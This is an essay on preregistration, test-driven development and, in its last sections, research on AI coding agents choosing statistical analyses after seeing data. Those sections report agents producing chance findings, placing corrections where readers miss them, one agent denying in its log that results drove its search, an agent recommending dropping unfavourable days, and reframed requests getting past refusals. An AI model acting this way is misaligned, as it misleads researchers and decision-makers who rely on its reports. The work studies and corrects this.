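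Another difficulty is that some researchers have access to the data before they write their plans. Psychologists who follow children for decades, for example, cannot collect new data for every question. Syed and Frankenhuis think such researchers can still write registered reports if they have not run the planned analysis and they declare what they already know. Peer Community In Registered Reports has a graded scale for these declarations. But reviewers can rarely verify them, and a researcher who has worked with earlier rounds of a survey may be able to guess the answer. Reviewers may also find a fatal flaw in the data when it is too late to collect them differently.

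Some journals offer results-blind review, in which the authors have finished the study but withhold the results from the reviewers. This reduces the reviewers' bias towards positive results and avoids the delay of waiting for review before starting the study. But it does not prevent p-hacking, because the authors could have tried many analyses before writing the paper.

Outsiders also can't always check whether authors followed the approved plan. In a 2021 census of journal policies cited by O'Mahony, only slightly more than half of the journals required authors to deposit the plan in an outside repository. If nobody publishes the plan, readers have to rely on the stage 2 reviewers to notice any changes.

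### Trials in machine learning

Machine learning has its own form of publication bias. Researchers compete to beat the best previous score on a benchmark, a standard test that many groups use, and often leave out the methods that failed. In *The pre-registration experiment*, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) argued that other groups then waste time unknowingly repeating those failures. They organised a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, for papers that contained an experimental protocol but no results. Authors had to argue from theory or earlier evidence that the experiment was worth running, and would run it only after acceptance.

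The proceedings of the *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* contain 23 papers, on subjects from video generation to playing Atari games. The organisers called this pilot successful when they announced *The pre-registration workshop* at NeurIPS 2021, and a second volume of proceedings followed in 2022. The two workshops show that some machine learning researchers are willing to write papers this way, but not that the format improves their results.

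Journals were slower to try registered reports. For a 2021 column in the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Odd Erik Gundersen checked the policies of the twenty top-ranked AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered registered reports. Despite its title, *The Case Against Registered Reports* considers six reasons why AI might not need them and rejects all six. For example, Gundersen answered the suggestion that most AI research is theoretical by noting that 81% of the papers at top AI conferences were experimental. He also rejected the suggestion that AI research is already rigorous, because researchers had failed to reproduce many published results on recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users.

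Gundersen accepted that the format is no use for theory, and he thought it unsuitable for new ideas that somebody else might publish first. It also fits badly with conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their best work, because most conferences have one deadline and one round of review a year. A conference could accept plans in one round and finished papers in the next, but some authors would miss the second deadline, leaving a published plan without results.

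### Whether experiments are too quick for advance review

Another objection is that machine learning experiments are too quick and iterative to need months of review. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents this objection in a dialogue about natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI concerned with human language. Socart, a sceptic, says NLP researchers get feedback from experiments much faster than doctors get it from clinical trials, so they have less need of reviewers to warn them of mistakes. His opponent, Zeny, replies that larger models are making experiments more expensive and more damaging to the environment. Socart answers that early review would save computing but not working hours, because the same people do the research and the reviewing.

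Both are right about some experiments. Waiting three months for permission to run a test that takes an afternoon makes little sense, but a reviewer who finds a design flaw before a team spends millions of dollars training one model could save most of that money. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) recommends registered reports partly for this reason. Researchers could also divide a project, exploring ideas freely on pilot data and then submitting a plan for one final test on fresh data.

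Quick experiments are also easier to p-hack. A team that can test a useless method in ten minutes can try twenty independent variations in an afternoon, and will probably get at least one false positive. A doctor cannot run a five-year trial twenty times and report the best result. Fixing the criterion in advance is therefore more important for quick experiments, even though their speed makes advance review inconvenient. A short dated plan might be enough for them.

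Public data cause a harder problem. Most NLP papers use datasets that anyone can download, so a researcher could run the whole experiment, see that it worked, and then submit the plan as if she had not started. Zeny suggests that researchers register their plans before anyone collects the data. Socart agrees that this would work, but objects that it would allow only one registered study per dataset and so rule out most NLP research. Zeny welcomes this as a reason to create new test data, since researchers as a group have already overfitted to the old benchmarks. Alternatively, an independent organisation could keep the test data secret until the reviewers had approved the plan.

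Søgaard and colleagues also question whether the format would do much for negative results. A researcher can show that a technique helps by finding one setting in which it works, but to show that it never helps, she would have to try every model, dataset and implementation. A report that it failed once may be worth very little, so reviewers may have good reason to prefer positive results.

This is a good argument against sweeping negative claims, but a registered report need not make one. It can test whether a particular technique improves a particular model on five named datasets by at least two percentage points. The answer "no" is then no harder to establish than "yes". Reviewers have to decide at stage 1 whether anyone would care about that answer.

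Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring reviewed plans only for confirmatory research where a false positive could do serious harm, such as work on legal or medical decision systems. They think mistakes elsewhere in NLP do little damage because other groups can quickly correct them. But they concede this is less true of training very large language models, which few groups can afford to repeat. Van Miltenburg and colleagues (2021), in *Preregistering NLP Research*, had wanted the format to be available much more widely, and argued that early review could save a lot of energy by preventing pointless experiments.

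A few outlets have moved in this direction. According to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023), the journal *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems* allows preregistration, which the paper describes as a decision to publish based on the research plan. The journal also publishes papers devoted to reproducing earlier work. Gundersen had pointed to many results in this area that other researchers could not reproduce.

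In the most radical proposal, *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"*, Massacci (2026) wants software engineering's main conferences to replace the usual paper with two separate publications. In the first year, authors would submit an idea and a plan for testing it. Once reviewers had accepted the plan, anyone could carry it out and submit a shorter report of the results the following year. This would fit the annual conference cycle and let others finish a plan its authors abandoned. The people testing an idea might also have less stake in its success than the people who thought of it.

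Socart raises an objection that applies here too. If anyone may carry out a registered plan, a laboratory with more computers can finish before the people who proposed it, so researchers may prefer to keep their best ideas private. Massacci would presumably answer that both publications should have full standing at the conference, so the proposers get credit either way. That would work only if universities and employers valued a good plan as highly as a good result.

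AI safety researchers have considered a similar scheme. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, describes a possible registry linked to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the result. The post concludes that it would probably not be worthwhile. Other people learn little from a failed experiment unless they know that someone competent ran it, and the experts who could judge that may have better things to do. Some plans might also reveal dangerous research, and a researcher who had promised to publish could not easily withdraw without drawing attention to it. The post suggests small grants for writing up negative results instead. This would be cheaper, but researchers would still choose which failures to report after seeing the results.

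## Test-first development in software

In test-driven development (TDD), a programmer sets a criterion for every few lines of code by writing a small test before writing the code. This is practical because the programmer can write such a test in less than a minute and a computer can run it almost instantly, whereas peer reviewers can take months to approve the criterion for a scientific study. The programmer Kent Beck says he rediscovered the method in the mid-1990s, and he later wrote the book that defined it.

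### The cycle

Beck's *Canon TDD* describes five steps. The programmer lists the situations the program should handle, then turns exactly one of them into a runnable test. She changes the code until that test and all the earlier ones pass. She may then refactor, which means tidying the code without changing what it does. Finally, she returns to the list and repeats these steps until it is empty. Shore (2005) recommends very small steps, usually no more than five lines of test and five lines of code, with about 30 seconds for each.

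Suppose a programmer needs a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, but years divisible by 100 are not, unless they are also divisible by 400. She lists four cases (2024, 2023, 1900 and 2000) and writes a test for the first:

`assert is_leap(2024) == True`

This line is an assertion, which states the answer the code should give. It fails because the function `is_leap` does not exist yet. The simplest code that passes the test treats every year as a leap year. Shore explicitly allows a hard-coded answer like this because the programmer will soon improve it. In the table, % gives the remainder of a division.

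| Test added | Why it fails at first | Code that passes every test so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 is a leap year | There is no function | `return True` |
| 2023 is not | The function accepts every year | `return year % 4 == 0` |
| 1900 is not | 1900 is divisible by 4 | `return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0` |
| 2000 is | The function rejects every century | `return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)` |

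The last line is hard to read, so she might refactor it to check century years for divisibility by 400 and all other years for divisibility by 4. She would then rerun the four tests to see whether she had broken anything.

Passing all four tests does not prove the function is correct. A function that returned True for 2000 and 2024 and False for every other year would also pass, but it would be wrong about 2028.

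### Tests agreed with a customer

The four leap-year tests are unit tests, which programmers write to check small pieces of their own code. An acceptance test checks whether the whole system does what the customer wants. According to C2 Wiki's *Acceptance Test*, the customer models such a test and may also write it. The Agile Alliance, which promotes agile software development, says some teams use acceptance tests as their only formal statement of what the business requires.

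For example, an insurer might want to change a person's policy on their eighteenth birthday. Someone born on 29 February 2008 turns 18 in 2026, which is not a leap year, so the policy could change on 28 February or 1 March. The insurer has to choose, because code that correctly identifies leap years doesn't determine which date to use. The team can record the choice as a test with a date of birth and an expected date. Shore writes in *The Art of Agile Development* that when business experts and programmers first create such tests together, they are often surprised by how much they have misunderstood each other.

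Acceptance tests can also catch mistakes that a programmer makes in both her code and her unit tests. If she believes that every fourth year is a leap year, she will write code that treats 1900 as a leap year and a unit test that accepts this result. A customer who knows that 1900 was not a leap year could write a test that exposes the error. Customers make mistakes too, which is one reason a failed acceptance test does not prove that the program is wrong.

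### How a test differs from a registered plan

Preregistration and test-first development both set the criterion before the work it will be used to judge, but they solve different problems. Readers may disagree about whether a paper followed its plan, but a computer checks whether a program passes a test, and the result should be the same whoever runs it.

The programmer can see the test while she works and can change it at any time. Beck expects her to add to her list of tests as she discovers new cases. He considers it a mistake to turn the whole list into runnable tests before writing any code, because passing the first test may lead her to change a decision that the others depend on. A scientist who wrote each criterion after seeing the previous result would have preregistered very little.

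TDD is also designed for repeated attempts. Suppose a programmer writes nineteen leap-year functions that fail the test for 1900 and a twentieth that passes. The twentieth is correct for 1900, just as it would have been if she had written it first. A scientist who ran twenty experiments on a useless treatment and reported only a significant one would mislead her readers, because that result could easily have arisen by chance. The leap-year function gives the same answer for 1900 every time, so rerunning it cannot turn a failure into a pass. If a program's output were partly random, however, rerunning a failed test until it passed would be misleading in the same way as reporting only the significant experiment.

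A test states what the program should do in a particular case, and does not protect an inference from chance. Concluding from four tests that a function works for every year is still an inference, and it depends on how well those four cases represent the rest. Adjusting the code many times can make that inference less safe, because the code may come to fit the tests and little else. This resembles the overfitting that Hitchcock and Sober describe.

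Programmers can also fit the criterion to the result. Beck warns against deleting assertions so that a test only appears to pass, and against copying the program's output into the test as the expected answer. If the function wrongly returned True for 1900 and the programmer pasted that into her test, the test would then pass only while the error remained. Beck says copying the output defeats the double checking that gives TDD much of its value. TDD does not prevent either practice, and an outsider can detect the change only if the team has kept a history of its tests.

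### Fewer defects and more time in industry

Beck wrote in 2002 that no study had categorically shown a difference between TDD and its alternatives, although he found the anecdotal evidence overwhelming. Gross (2020) wrote in *Threats to Validity in TDD Research* that both statements still seemed true.

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from a 2008 study by Nagappan and colleagues. They compared one team at IBM and three at Microsoft that used test-driven development (TDD) with similar teams that did not. Before release, the TDD teams' products had about 40% to 90% fewer defects for their size. According to the figures in Kelly's *Study on benefits of TDD*, the reduction was smallest for IBM's team, which wrote drivers, and largest for the team working on Microsoft's Visual Studio. The teams' managers estimated that TDD increased initial development time by 15% to 35%.

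Aranda (2012) reviews the study in *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development* and calls it one of the stronger papers on the subject. Nagappan and colleagues made the comparison after the projects had finished, so they could not have influenced the data as the teams produced them. But Aranda points out that the Microsoft teams had chosen TDD themselves and that nobody enforced it. A team that volunteers for extra testing may already care more about defects, and may produce better code whatever method it uses.

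In *A Longitudinal Study of the Use of a Test-Driven Development Practice*, Sanchez, Williams and Maximilien followed an IBM team that used TDD for five years and ten releases. The quality of its product stayed higher than before the team adopted the method. But the team wrote its tests "before or while" it wrote the code, so the tests did not always come first. Strict TDD seems to be rare. Gross cites one study that found it in only 0.8% of about 257,000 public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and another that found it among 1.7% of 2,443 developers.

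*The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity*, by Rafique and Misic, pooled 27 studies and found a small improvement in quality and little or no effect on productivity. Both the gain in quality and the loss of productivity were much larger in industrial studies than in academic ones. Productivity also fell further where the TDD group put much more effort into testing than the comparison group. Some of the lost productivity, and perhaps some of the gain in quality, may therefore come from doing more testing. Gross adds that a separate review by Turhan and colleagues found larger gains in quality in the less rigorous studies, which is a reason to be cautious about the largest reported gains.

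### Experiments with newcomers

Many of these studies compared TDD with the waterfall approach, in which programmers write the whole program before testing it. TDD might do better in such a comparison because its users test early and often, even if writing the tests first has no benefit. Iterative test-last development is a better control because programmers work in the same short cycles as in TDD but write each test after the code it checks.

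Santos, Vegas and colleagues, in *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development*, used this control in 12 experiments at eight universities and four companies. The 411 participants were all new to TDD. They had two and a half hours for each task, which was most often to write a program that calculated bowling scores or steered an imaginary Mars rover around a grid. The researchers scored each program by the percentage of tests it passed in a suite hidden from participants.

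On average, programs written with TDD scored about 7 points lower than those written test-last. The 95% confidence interval runs from 14.5 points lower to 0.4 points higher, so chance could explain the difference, but any average benefit from TDD under these conditions is probably very small. The results varied widely between sites. At one university, test-last averaged 65% and TDD 36%. At one company, test-last averaged 50% and TDD 68%, but only eight people took part.

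In seven of the experiments, every participant used test-last development before TDD. Practice should have raised their TDD scores, although tiredness or impatience with a second new method could have lowered them. Professionals' scores fell more with TDD than students' did, and Santos and colleagues suggest this may be because professionals are more resistant to change.

The experiments provide little evidence about people who have used TDD for months. Santos and colleagues think its benefits may appear only after long practice, and note that the most favourable studies usually lasted months or years. Those studies also tended to measure the output of whole teams on real products, and mostly compared TDD with waterfall. Across the earlier studies for which Santos and colleagues could calculate an effect, quality with TDD ranged from 39% worse to 267% better.

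### Separating order from step size

TDD combines several habits, so comparing it with another method cannot show which habits matter. Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016), in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, measured the habits separately. They collected 82 records, each covering one person's work on one programming task, from 39 professionals at two companies. The participants had come to five-day workshops on testing, where they learned both TDD and iterative test-last development.

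A plug-in in each participant's programming software recorded every edit and test run, with the time. Fucci and colleagues divided this log into cycles, each ending when all the tests passed. If a developer added a test for a bowling score, saw it fail, wrote the scoring code and saw the test pass, the plug-in classified the cycle as test-first. If she wrote the scoring code before its test, it classified the cycle as test-last. From these cycles, Fucci and colleagues calculated four numbers for each record:

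- the median length of a cycle
- the variation in length, measured as the median distance from that typical length
- the percentage of cycles that were test-first
- the percentage of cycles spent on refactoring

Suppose a developer completes five cycles, lasting 4, 5, 6, 7 and 20 minutes. The median length is 6 minutes. The cycles differ from that median by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 14 minutes, so the variation, measured as the median of these differences, is 1 minute. If three of the cycles were test-first and one was refactoring, the test-first share is 60% and the refactoring share is 20%.

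Fucci and colleagues measured quality with their own acceptance tests. For each requirement that a developer had at least partly met, they calculated the percentage of assertions that her program passed, and then took the average. They began with a statistical model containing all four habits and removed whatever added too little to its predictions. For quality, they ended with:

quality = 77.7 − 0.34 × cycle length − 0.43 × variation − 0.25 × refactoring percentage

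The developer in the example has a predicted score of about 70%. If all her cycles had lasted four times as long, the prediction would be about 63%. Changing the percentage of test-first cycles would not change the prediction, because that measure dropped out of the model, as it also did in the model for productivity.

The apparent harm from refactoring may be an artefact of the measurement. Fucci and colleagues suspect that some developers added new, untested features while refactoring, which the plug-in could not distinguish from pure refactoring. The model also explains only about 12% of the variation in quality, so most of that variation was unrelated to these habits, at least as the study measured them.

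### Two test suites with opposite results

The studies by Fucci and Santos both depend on a test oracle, a means of determining whether a program's output is correct. In both studies, the oracle was a suite of tests that the researchers had written. Uyaguari, Acuña and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant information in TDD experiment reporting*, examined how much the choice of suite can affect the result.

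*An industry experiment on the effects of test-driven development* (2017), by Tosun and colleagues, reported an experiment with 24 professionals. Its analysis covered three tasks and found no significant difference in quality between TDD and iterative test-last development. Uyaguari and colleagues later left out the hardest task and scored the programs for the other two with two different test suites. The writers of one suite had relied on their own judgement. The other suite used equivalence partitioning, which divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and tests an example from each. For the leap-year function, the groups could be ordinary years, ordinary leap years, century years that are leap years, century years that are not, and invalid inputs such as words.

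| Test suite | Average score, test-last | Average score, TDD | Apparent effect of TDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on judgement | 63.7% | 85.7% | 21.9 points better |
| Equivalence partitioning | 42.6% | 29.7% | 12.8 points worse |

Both effects were statistically significant, although the programs were the same. The two suites had also looked about equally thorough, since each ran nearly every line of a correct program.

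Neither figure isolates the effect of TDD, because every participant used test-last for the rover task and TDD for the bowling task. The suite based on judgement gave higher scores than the other suite on both tasks, by about 21 points for the rover and 56 for bowling. This 35-point difference was enough to reverse the result. A better design would have had half the participants use each method on each task, so that a suite lenient on bowling would have favoured both methods equally.

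Researchers must also decide what to do when a participant's program does not fit the tests, for example because a function has the wrong name. They can score the program as it is, correct the name, or rework the code more heavily so that the tests work on an unexpected but valid solution. Uyaguari and colleagues found that this choice also changed the scores, though it affected the conclusions less than the choice of suite did. Published TDD experiments usually do not report the test suites or explain how the researchers applied them.

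These choices are researcher degrees of freedom. An experimenter with both suites could report whichever one favoured her view of TDD. Naming the suite in a preregistration would remove that freedom, but it would not show that she had picked the better measure. The same uncertainty affects Fucci and colleagues' results, since they appear to have used the judgement-based suite for the rover task.

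### Whether order does the work

Fucci and colleagues concluded that the order of test and code may not matter much, provided that developers keep writing tests and work in short, steady steps. Their evidence that short steps improve quality is weaker than this conclusion implies. A cycle ended only when all the tests passed, so a struggling developer would have had long cycles because her code kept failing. Skill could also produce both steady cycles and good programs. Fucci and colleagues cite an earlier study by Müller and Höfer, in which the length of cycles and its variation best distinguished experts from novices. Fucci and colleagues also did not include in their model which task each record came from, although Santos and colleagues found that the task largely determined quality.

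The finding about order is imprecise too. The correlation between quality and the percentage of test-first cycles was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.10 to 0.33, even if each of the 82 records is treated as independent. That interval includes 0.27, which is about the correlation between quality and shorter cycles, so the data do not rule out that order matters as much as cycle length. Few participants worked test-first most of the time. In the median record, a third of the cycles were test-first, and no record had more than 88%, so the study could not compare strict TDD with working entirely without it.

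Other experiments also found little evidence that order matters. Fucci and colleagues describe two by Pančur and Ciglarič, who kept step sizes similar in the TDD and test-last groups and found no evidence that order affected quality or productivity. *Conformance Factor in Test-driven Development*, by Fucci, Turhan and Oivo, compared 34 students and found no advantage for TDD. Students in the TDD group who followed the cycle more closely wrote slightly better programs, but the relationship was weak. *Impact of process conformance on the effects of test-driven development* (2014), by the same researchers, studied 22 participants and found no reliable link between following the cycle and quality, productivity or the number of tests. Together with the 12 experiments by Santos and colleagues, these results make a large benefit from order unlikely for newcomers doing small tasks with clear requirements.

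However, none of this shows that it is safe to set a criterion after the result is known. In Fucci and colleagues' study, every developer received a fixed list of requirements before starting, and the researchers judged the programs with tests that the developers could not change. Developers who wrote their own tests last still knew what the program was supposed to do. The study therefore compared different times for writing tests, all of them after the requirements were fixed. Fucci and colleagues accept that writing tests first might help when requirements are unclear or likely to change, a benefit their study could not detect.

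Writing a test first may also improve the test. Someone who writes it afterwards may accept whatever answer the code gives, as in the mistake Beck describes. Watching a new test fail is useful because it shows that the test can detect a missing feature. A test that passes the first time might not be checking anything.

Other methods can also provide these benefits. Santos and colleagues checked their own test suites by planting small faults in working programs, and the suites detected 82% of the faults in the rover program and 94% in the bowling program. A tester who has not seen the code can also write a good test from the requirements after the programmer has finished. Writing the test first is more useful when the same person or AI agent writes both the code and the tests, because the test cannot copy a mistake from code that does not exist yet. It can still contain a mistake about the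 requirement, such as treating 1900 as a leap year.

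## How AI agents select favourable analyses

Coding agents can try many analyses in the time a person needs for one, and recent experiments show that they often report one that looks good by chance. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 trials of an imaginary programme to help people find work. Each trial had 2,000 participants and measured nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, at six and twelve months. The programme had no effect on any of them. They gave an agent the data from one trial and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. They fixed the general type of regression but let the agent choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the participants to include and the control variables.

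The four agents reported significant results in 54% to 98% of the trials, whereas an analysis fixed in advance should have given significant results in about 5%.

| Agent | Reports with a significant main finding | Of those, openings with no concrete reason to doubt it | Both, as a share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna (OpenAI) | 97 of 99 | 85% | 83% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol (OpenAI) | 88 of 100 | 70% | 62% |
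| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 74 of 100 | 31% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 52 of 97 | 35% | 19% |

Nine outcomes at two dates allow 18 tests. If these were independent, at least one would be significant by chance 60% of the time. The tests overlap, so the true figure is lower. Luna could reach 98% only by also searching through subgroups and control variables.

The analyses themselves were mostly sound. Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that Luna had written for similar trials and ran them on thousands of new datasets that contained no real effects. Between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant, close to the 5% expected by chance. The false positives therefore came from choosing the analysis after seeing the data, which preregistration is meant to prevent in human research.

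The prompt invited the agents to explore, so it may be unfair to blame them for doing so. It also asked them to discuss the finding's exploratory nature, and a lucky result does little harm if readers are told it may be luck. For the two Claude models, the opening of 65% of Sonnet's significant reports and 54% of Opus's included a warning that the finding failed a correction or was consistent with chance, compared with 18% of Sol's and 1% of Luna's. The last column of the table is therefore a better guide than the first to how often a hasty reader would be misled, though it is a little strict because merely calling a finding exploratory did not count as a reason for doubt.

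Luna did no better with real data. Gunsilius and colleagues took three published economics experiments and either shuffled the treatment among the participants or invented a treatment that nobody had received. Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 such datasets. Gunsilius and colleagues also cite a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, said they regularly used coding agents.

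### Replaying the agent

Gelman and Loken's forking paths are hard to measure in people, because a researcher cannot forget her data and start again with a different sample. A coding agent can. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how much an agent's choice of analysis depended on the results:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports an analysis, its p-value and the code that produced it.
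2. The researchers draw many random subsamples of the data, never including the same participant twice in one subsample.
3. They run the agent's code on each subsample. A subsample counts as favourable if its p-value is at least as small as the reported one.
4. They restart the agent with the original prompt on some favourable and some unfavourable subsamples. It has no memory of the first run.
5. They count how often it chooses the same analysis again, meaning the same statistical model and the same null hypothesis.

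If the agent ignores the results when it chooses, it should return to the original analysis about equally often in both kinds of subsample. If it returns more often when the data are favourable, the reported p-value is too small. The size of the problem is

λ = a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

where p is the reported p-value, a₁ is the share of favourable subsamples in which the agent chose the same analysis, and a₀ is the share of unfavourable ones. The bottom of the fraction is how often the agent would choose the analysis overall if there were no effect, since a p-value as small as p would then occur with probability p. So λ measures how much likelier the agent is to choose the analysis when the result looks at least this good. The corrected p-value is λ × p.

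Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03 and λ is 2.42. If there were no effect and the analysis had been fixed in advance, a result this good would turn up 3% of the time. But the agent is 2.42 times as likely to report this analysis when the result is this good, so such results would make up 7.3% of the times it reports the analysis. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.073, which is no longer significant.

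The 2.42 comes from a real example with a smaller p-value. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna survey data from 46 countries and asked for the most compelling finding on whether people in countries with more immigrants supported the welfare state less. Luna reported that support for helping the unemployed was lower in those countries (p = 0.0123). It chose the same analysis again in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, so a₁ is 0.158 and a₀ is 0.064. The corrected p-value is about 0.030, so this finding stays significant.

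The agent Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes and then picked the one with the clearest negative estimate. In its log, it called the search a "breadth check" and denied that results were driving it. An agent's account of how it chose an analysis is therefore a poor substitute for rerunning the agent and observing what it chooses.

Selection was much stronger in the simulated trials, where the median λ was 19. Correction reduced the share of false findings that were significant from 98% to 5% in these trials, and from 97% to 6% in the real datasets with fake treatments.

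### What the correction needs

The method makes some familiar assumptions. The p-value must be one that would have been valid if someone had fixed the analysis in advance. The participants, or whole groups of them, must also be independent of one another, which rules out most data in which each observation depends on the last, such as share prices. The agent must write correct code, describe its analysis truthfully and recognise when two analyses are the same. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "trust your agent" and suggest having a stronger model check the work of a weaker one.

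The other assumptions are harder to meet. Someone must write the prompt without looking at the data and then leave the agent alone. If a researcher dislikes the first answer and asks for another, her own choices affect the result, and nobody can rerun her decision process.

The agent's choices must also depend on the results in much the same way in a subsample as in the full data. This could fail if the agent notices a modest pattern among 2,000 people but cannot distinguish it from noise among 200. More replays would not help, because they would only measure the agent's behaviour on small samples more precisely.

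Finally, the method works only if the agent chooses the same analysis reasonably often. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, no replay repeated Luna's original choice, so nothing could be calculated and Gunsilius and colleagues treated the finding as not significant. This becomes more likely as the request gets vaguer, so the method is least informative about the most open-ended searches.

The correction also misses real effects that a test fixed in advance would find. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated further trials in which the programme did raise employment.

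| True rise in employment | Detected by a test named in advance | Detected by Luna's analysis after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 percentage points | 79% | 49% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99% | 88% |

Each corrected result took 240 replays, while the test named in advance took one run of a short program. A researcher who knows she cares about employment should therefore name it beforehand. Gunsilius and colleagues agree that specifying the whole analysis in the prompt would remove the problem, but they think it would also remove much of the reason for using an agent. Their method is more useful to someone who does not know which outcome to test, because testing the wrong one would have missed the effect.

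### Why the agents' own corrections fail

Agents often correct their p-values for multiple testing without being asked. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method, a refinement, also multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests.

Gunsilius and colleagues examined these corrections with data from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study, which surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked each agent for the most statistically compelling finding it could defend. Sol reported that the rise had increased employment (p = 0.027). It then counted the 26 analyses it had run and applied Holm's method, which raised the p-value to 0.70.

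Sol's count of 26 is wrong because it covers only the analyses Sol ran on these data and leaves out those it would have run on different data. Gelman and Loken raise this objection to counting tests. When Gunsilius and colleagues replayed Sol on subsamples, it counted between 6 and 194 tests, and at least a quarter of the replays chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. A valid list would have to include every analysis Sol might report. The replays produced 129 of these, and correcting for even 38 would raise the p-value to 1. Sol's list was therefore too short to guarantee a valid correction, but correcting for it still eliminated a finding whose p-value was 0.053 after the replay correction.

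Real findings can disappear in the same way. In 49 simulated trials with a moderate true effect, Sol reported the same analysis each time, but corrected its p-value in 40 trials and not in the other nine. Sol's decisions about when to correct left 30 of the 49 findings significant, while a correction based on how Sol chose that analysis in trials without an effect left 39 significant.

The agents also tended to put their corrections where readers could easily miss them. In the trials with no effects, Sol and the two Claude models corrected nearly all of their significant findings and Luna corrected 58%, but none of the agents submitted the corrected figure as its main p-value. Depending on the agent, only 7% to 25% of the reports with significant findings gave the corrected figure in the opening. A careful reader could still have used the corrections to reject many of the false findings.

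### Requests for a better result

The simulated trials tested agents under a fixed prompt, but in ordinary work people can keep prompting the agent. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps staff at Meta with A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results. The agent decides which procedures to run, but ordinary code calculates every number it reports. This protects against invented figures, but the agent can still select favourable ones. In some sessions, it recommended p-hacking, such as dropping days with unfavourable readings.

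Some staff encouraged it. One asked whether any seven-day period was significant, and another wanted a valid reason to remove an inconvenient date. If a product change has no effect and someone tests each week of a four-week trial separately, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. Testing every seven-day period raises it further. Such searches used to take an analyst hours, which limited how many people would attempt them, but the agent does them in seconds.

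Meta now audits completed sessions for this kind of search. Staff may look anywhere when trying to find a fault, but Daley and colleagues say that the decision to launch a product should depend on measures, success criteria and a duration fixed before the test began. Their account shows that p-hacking happens in real work, but they don't report how many sessions involved it.

In a Stanford working paper, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), Asher and colleagues studied how coding agents respond to requests to p-hack. The agents tended to refuse open requests, but Daley and colleagues note that reframing the request could get past the refusal. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, add that ordinary prompts and prompts that hinted at a preferred direction shifted the estimates only modestly.

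This is reassuring about agents that receive a neutral question, but less so about refusal as a safeguard, because searching for a favourable analysis is just as misleading when the request sounds respectable. In their simulated trials, Gunsilius and colleagues asked only for a compelling finding, not for p-hacking.

### The same estimates with a different verdict

An agent can also mislead without changing its estimates much. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data: whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In 10% of runs with a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. When the prompt told it to look for supporting results, the figure rose to 90%, although its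 estimates hardly changed.

Alizadeh and colleagues explain this by separating the choice of analyses from the rule that turns their results into a verdict. Such a rule might be that the data support the hypothesis if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. Under the biased prompt, Claude Code left the rule out rather than weakening it, so it could base its verdict on whichever results fitted. With the neutral prompt, it had produced about 53 estimates per run, about 19% of them negative and significant, so a typical run contained about ten results that someone could cite in favour of the hypothesis. The human teams averaged 16 estimates in total.

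A plan that listed only the regressions would therefore not have prevented the change of verdict. It would also have had to state which pattern of results counts as support, which Lakens thinks human researchers often leave out. An agent that writes its own plan may not keep even to the list of regressions. Every Claude Code run went beyond its plan, carrying out 2.6 times as many analyses as planned on average. The human teams also exceeded their plans, carrying out 1.8 times as many.

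### The agentic bootstrap

Miao and colleagues instead tried to influence agents by assigning them beliefs. They told each agent that it either favoured or opposed immigration, and asked all of them to analyse the same data rigorously. They did the same for three other disputed questions, including whether coffee is good for health. Each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted 100 models in ten rounds and then chose one to report.

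The agents' findings tended to match their assigned beliefs. On immigration, the gap between the two sides' findings was 72% as large as the gap between those of human researchers with opposing views. The agents' gap was close to zero in the first round, widened as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and widened again when they chose what to report. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration was unrelated to attitudes.

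A reviewer who saw only the finished reports would have found little to object to. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 analyses, and human experts who read a sample of 40 approved 31 by majority. Review of a finished analysis mostly tests whether an AI model can reach correct conclusions. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) distinguish this ability from the stability of those conclusions when someone hints at the desired answer.

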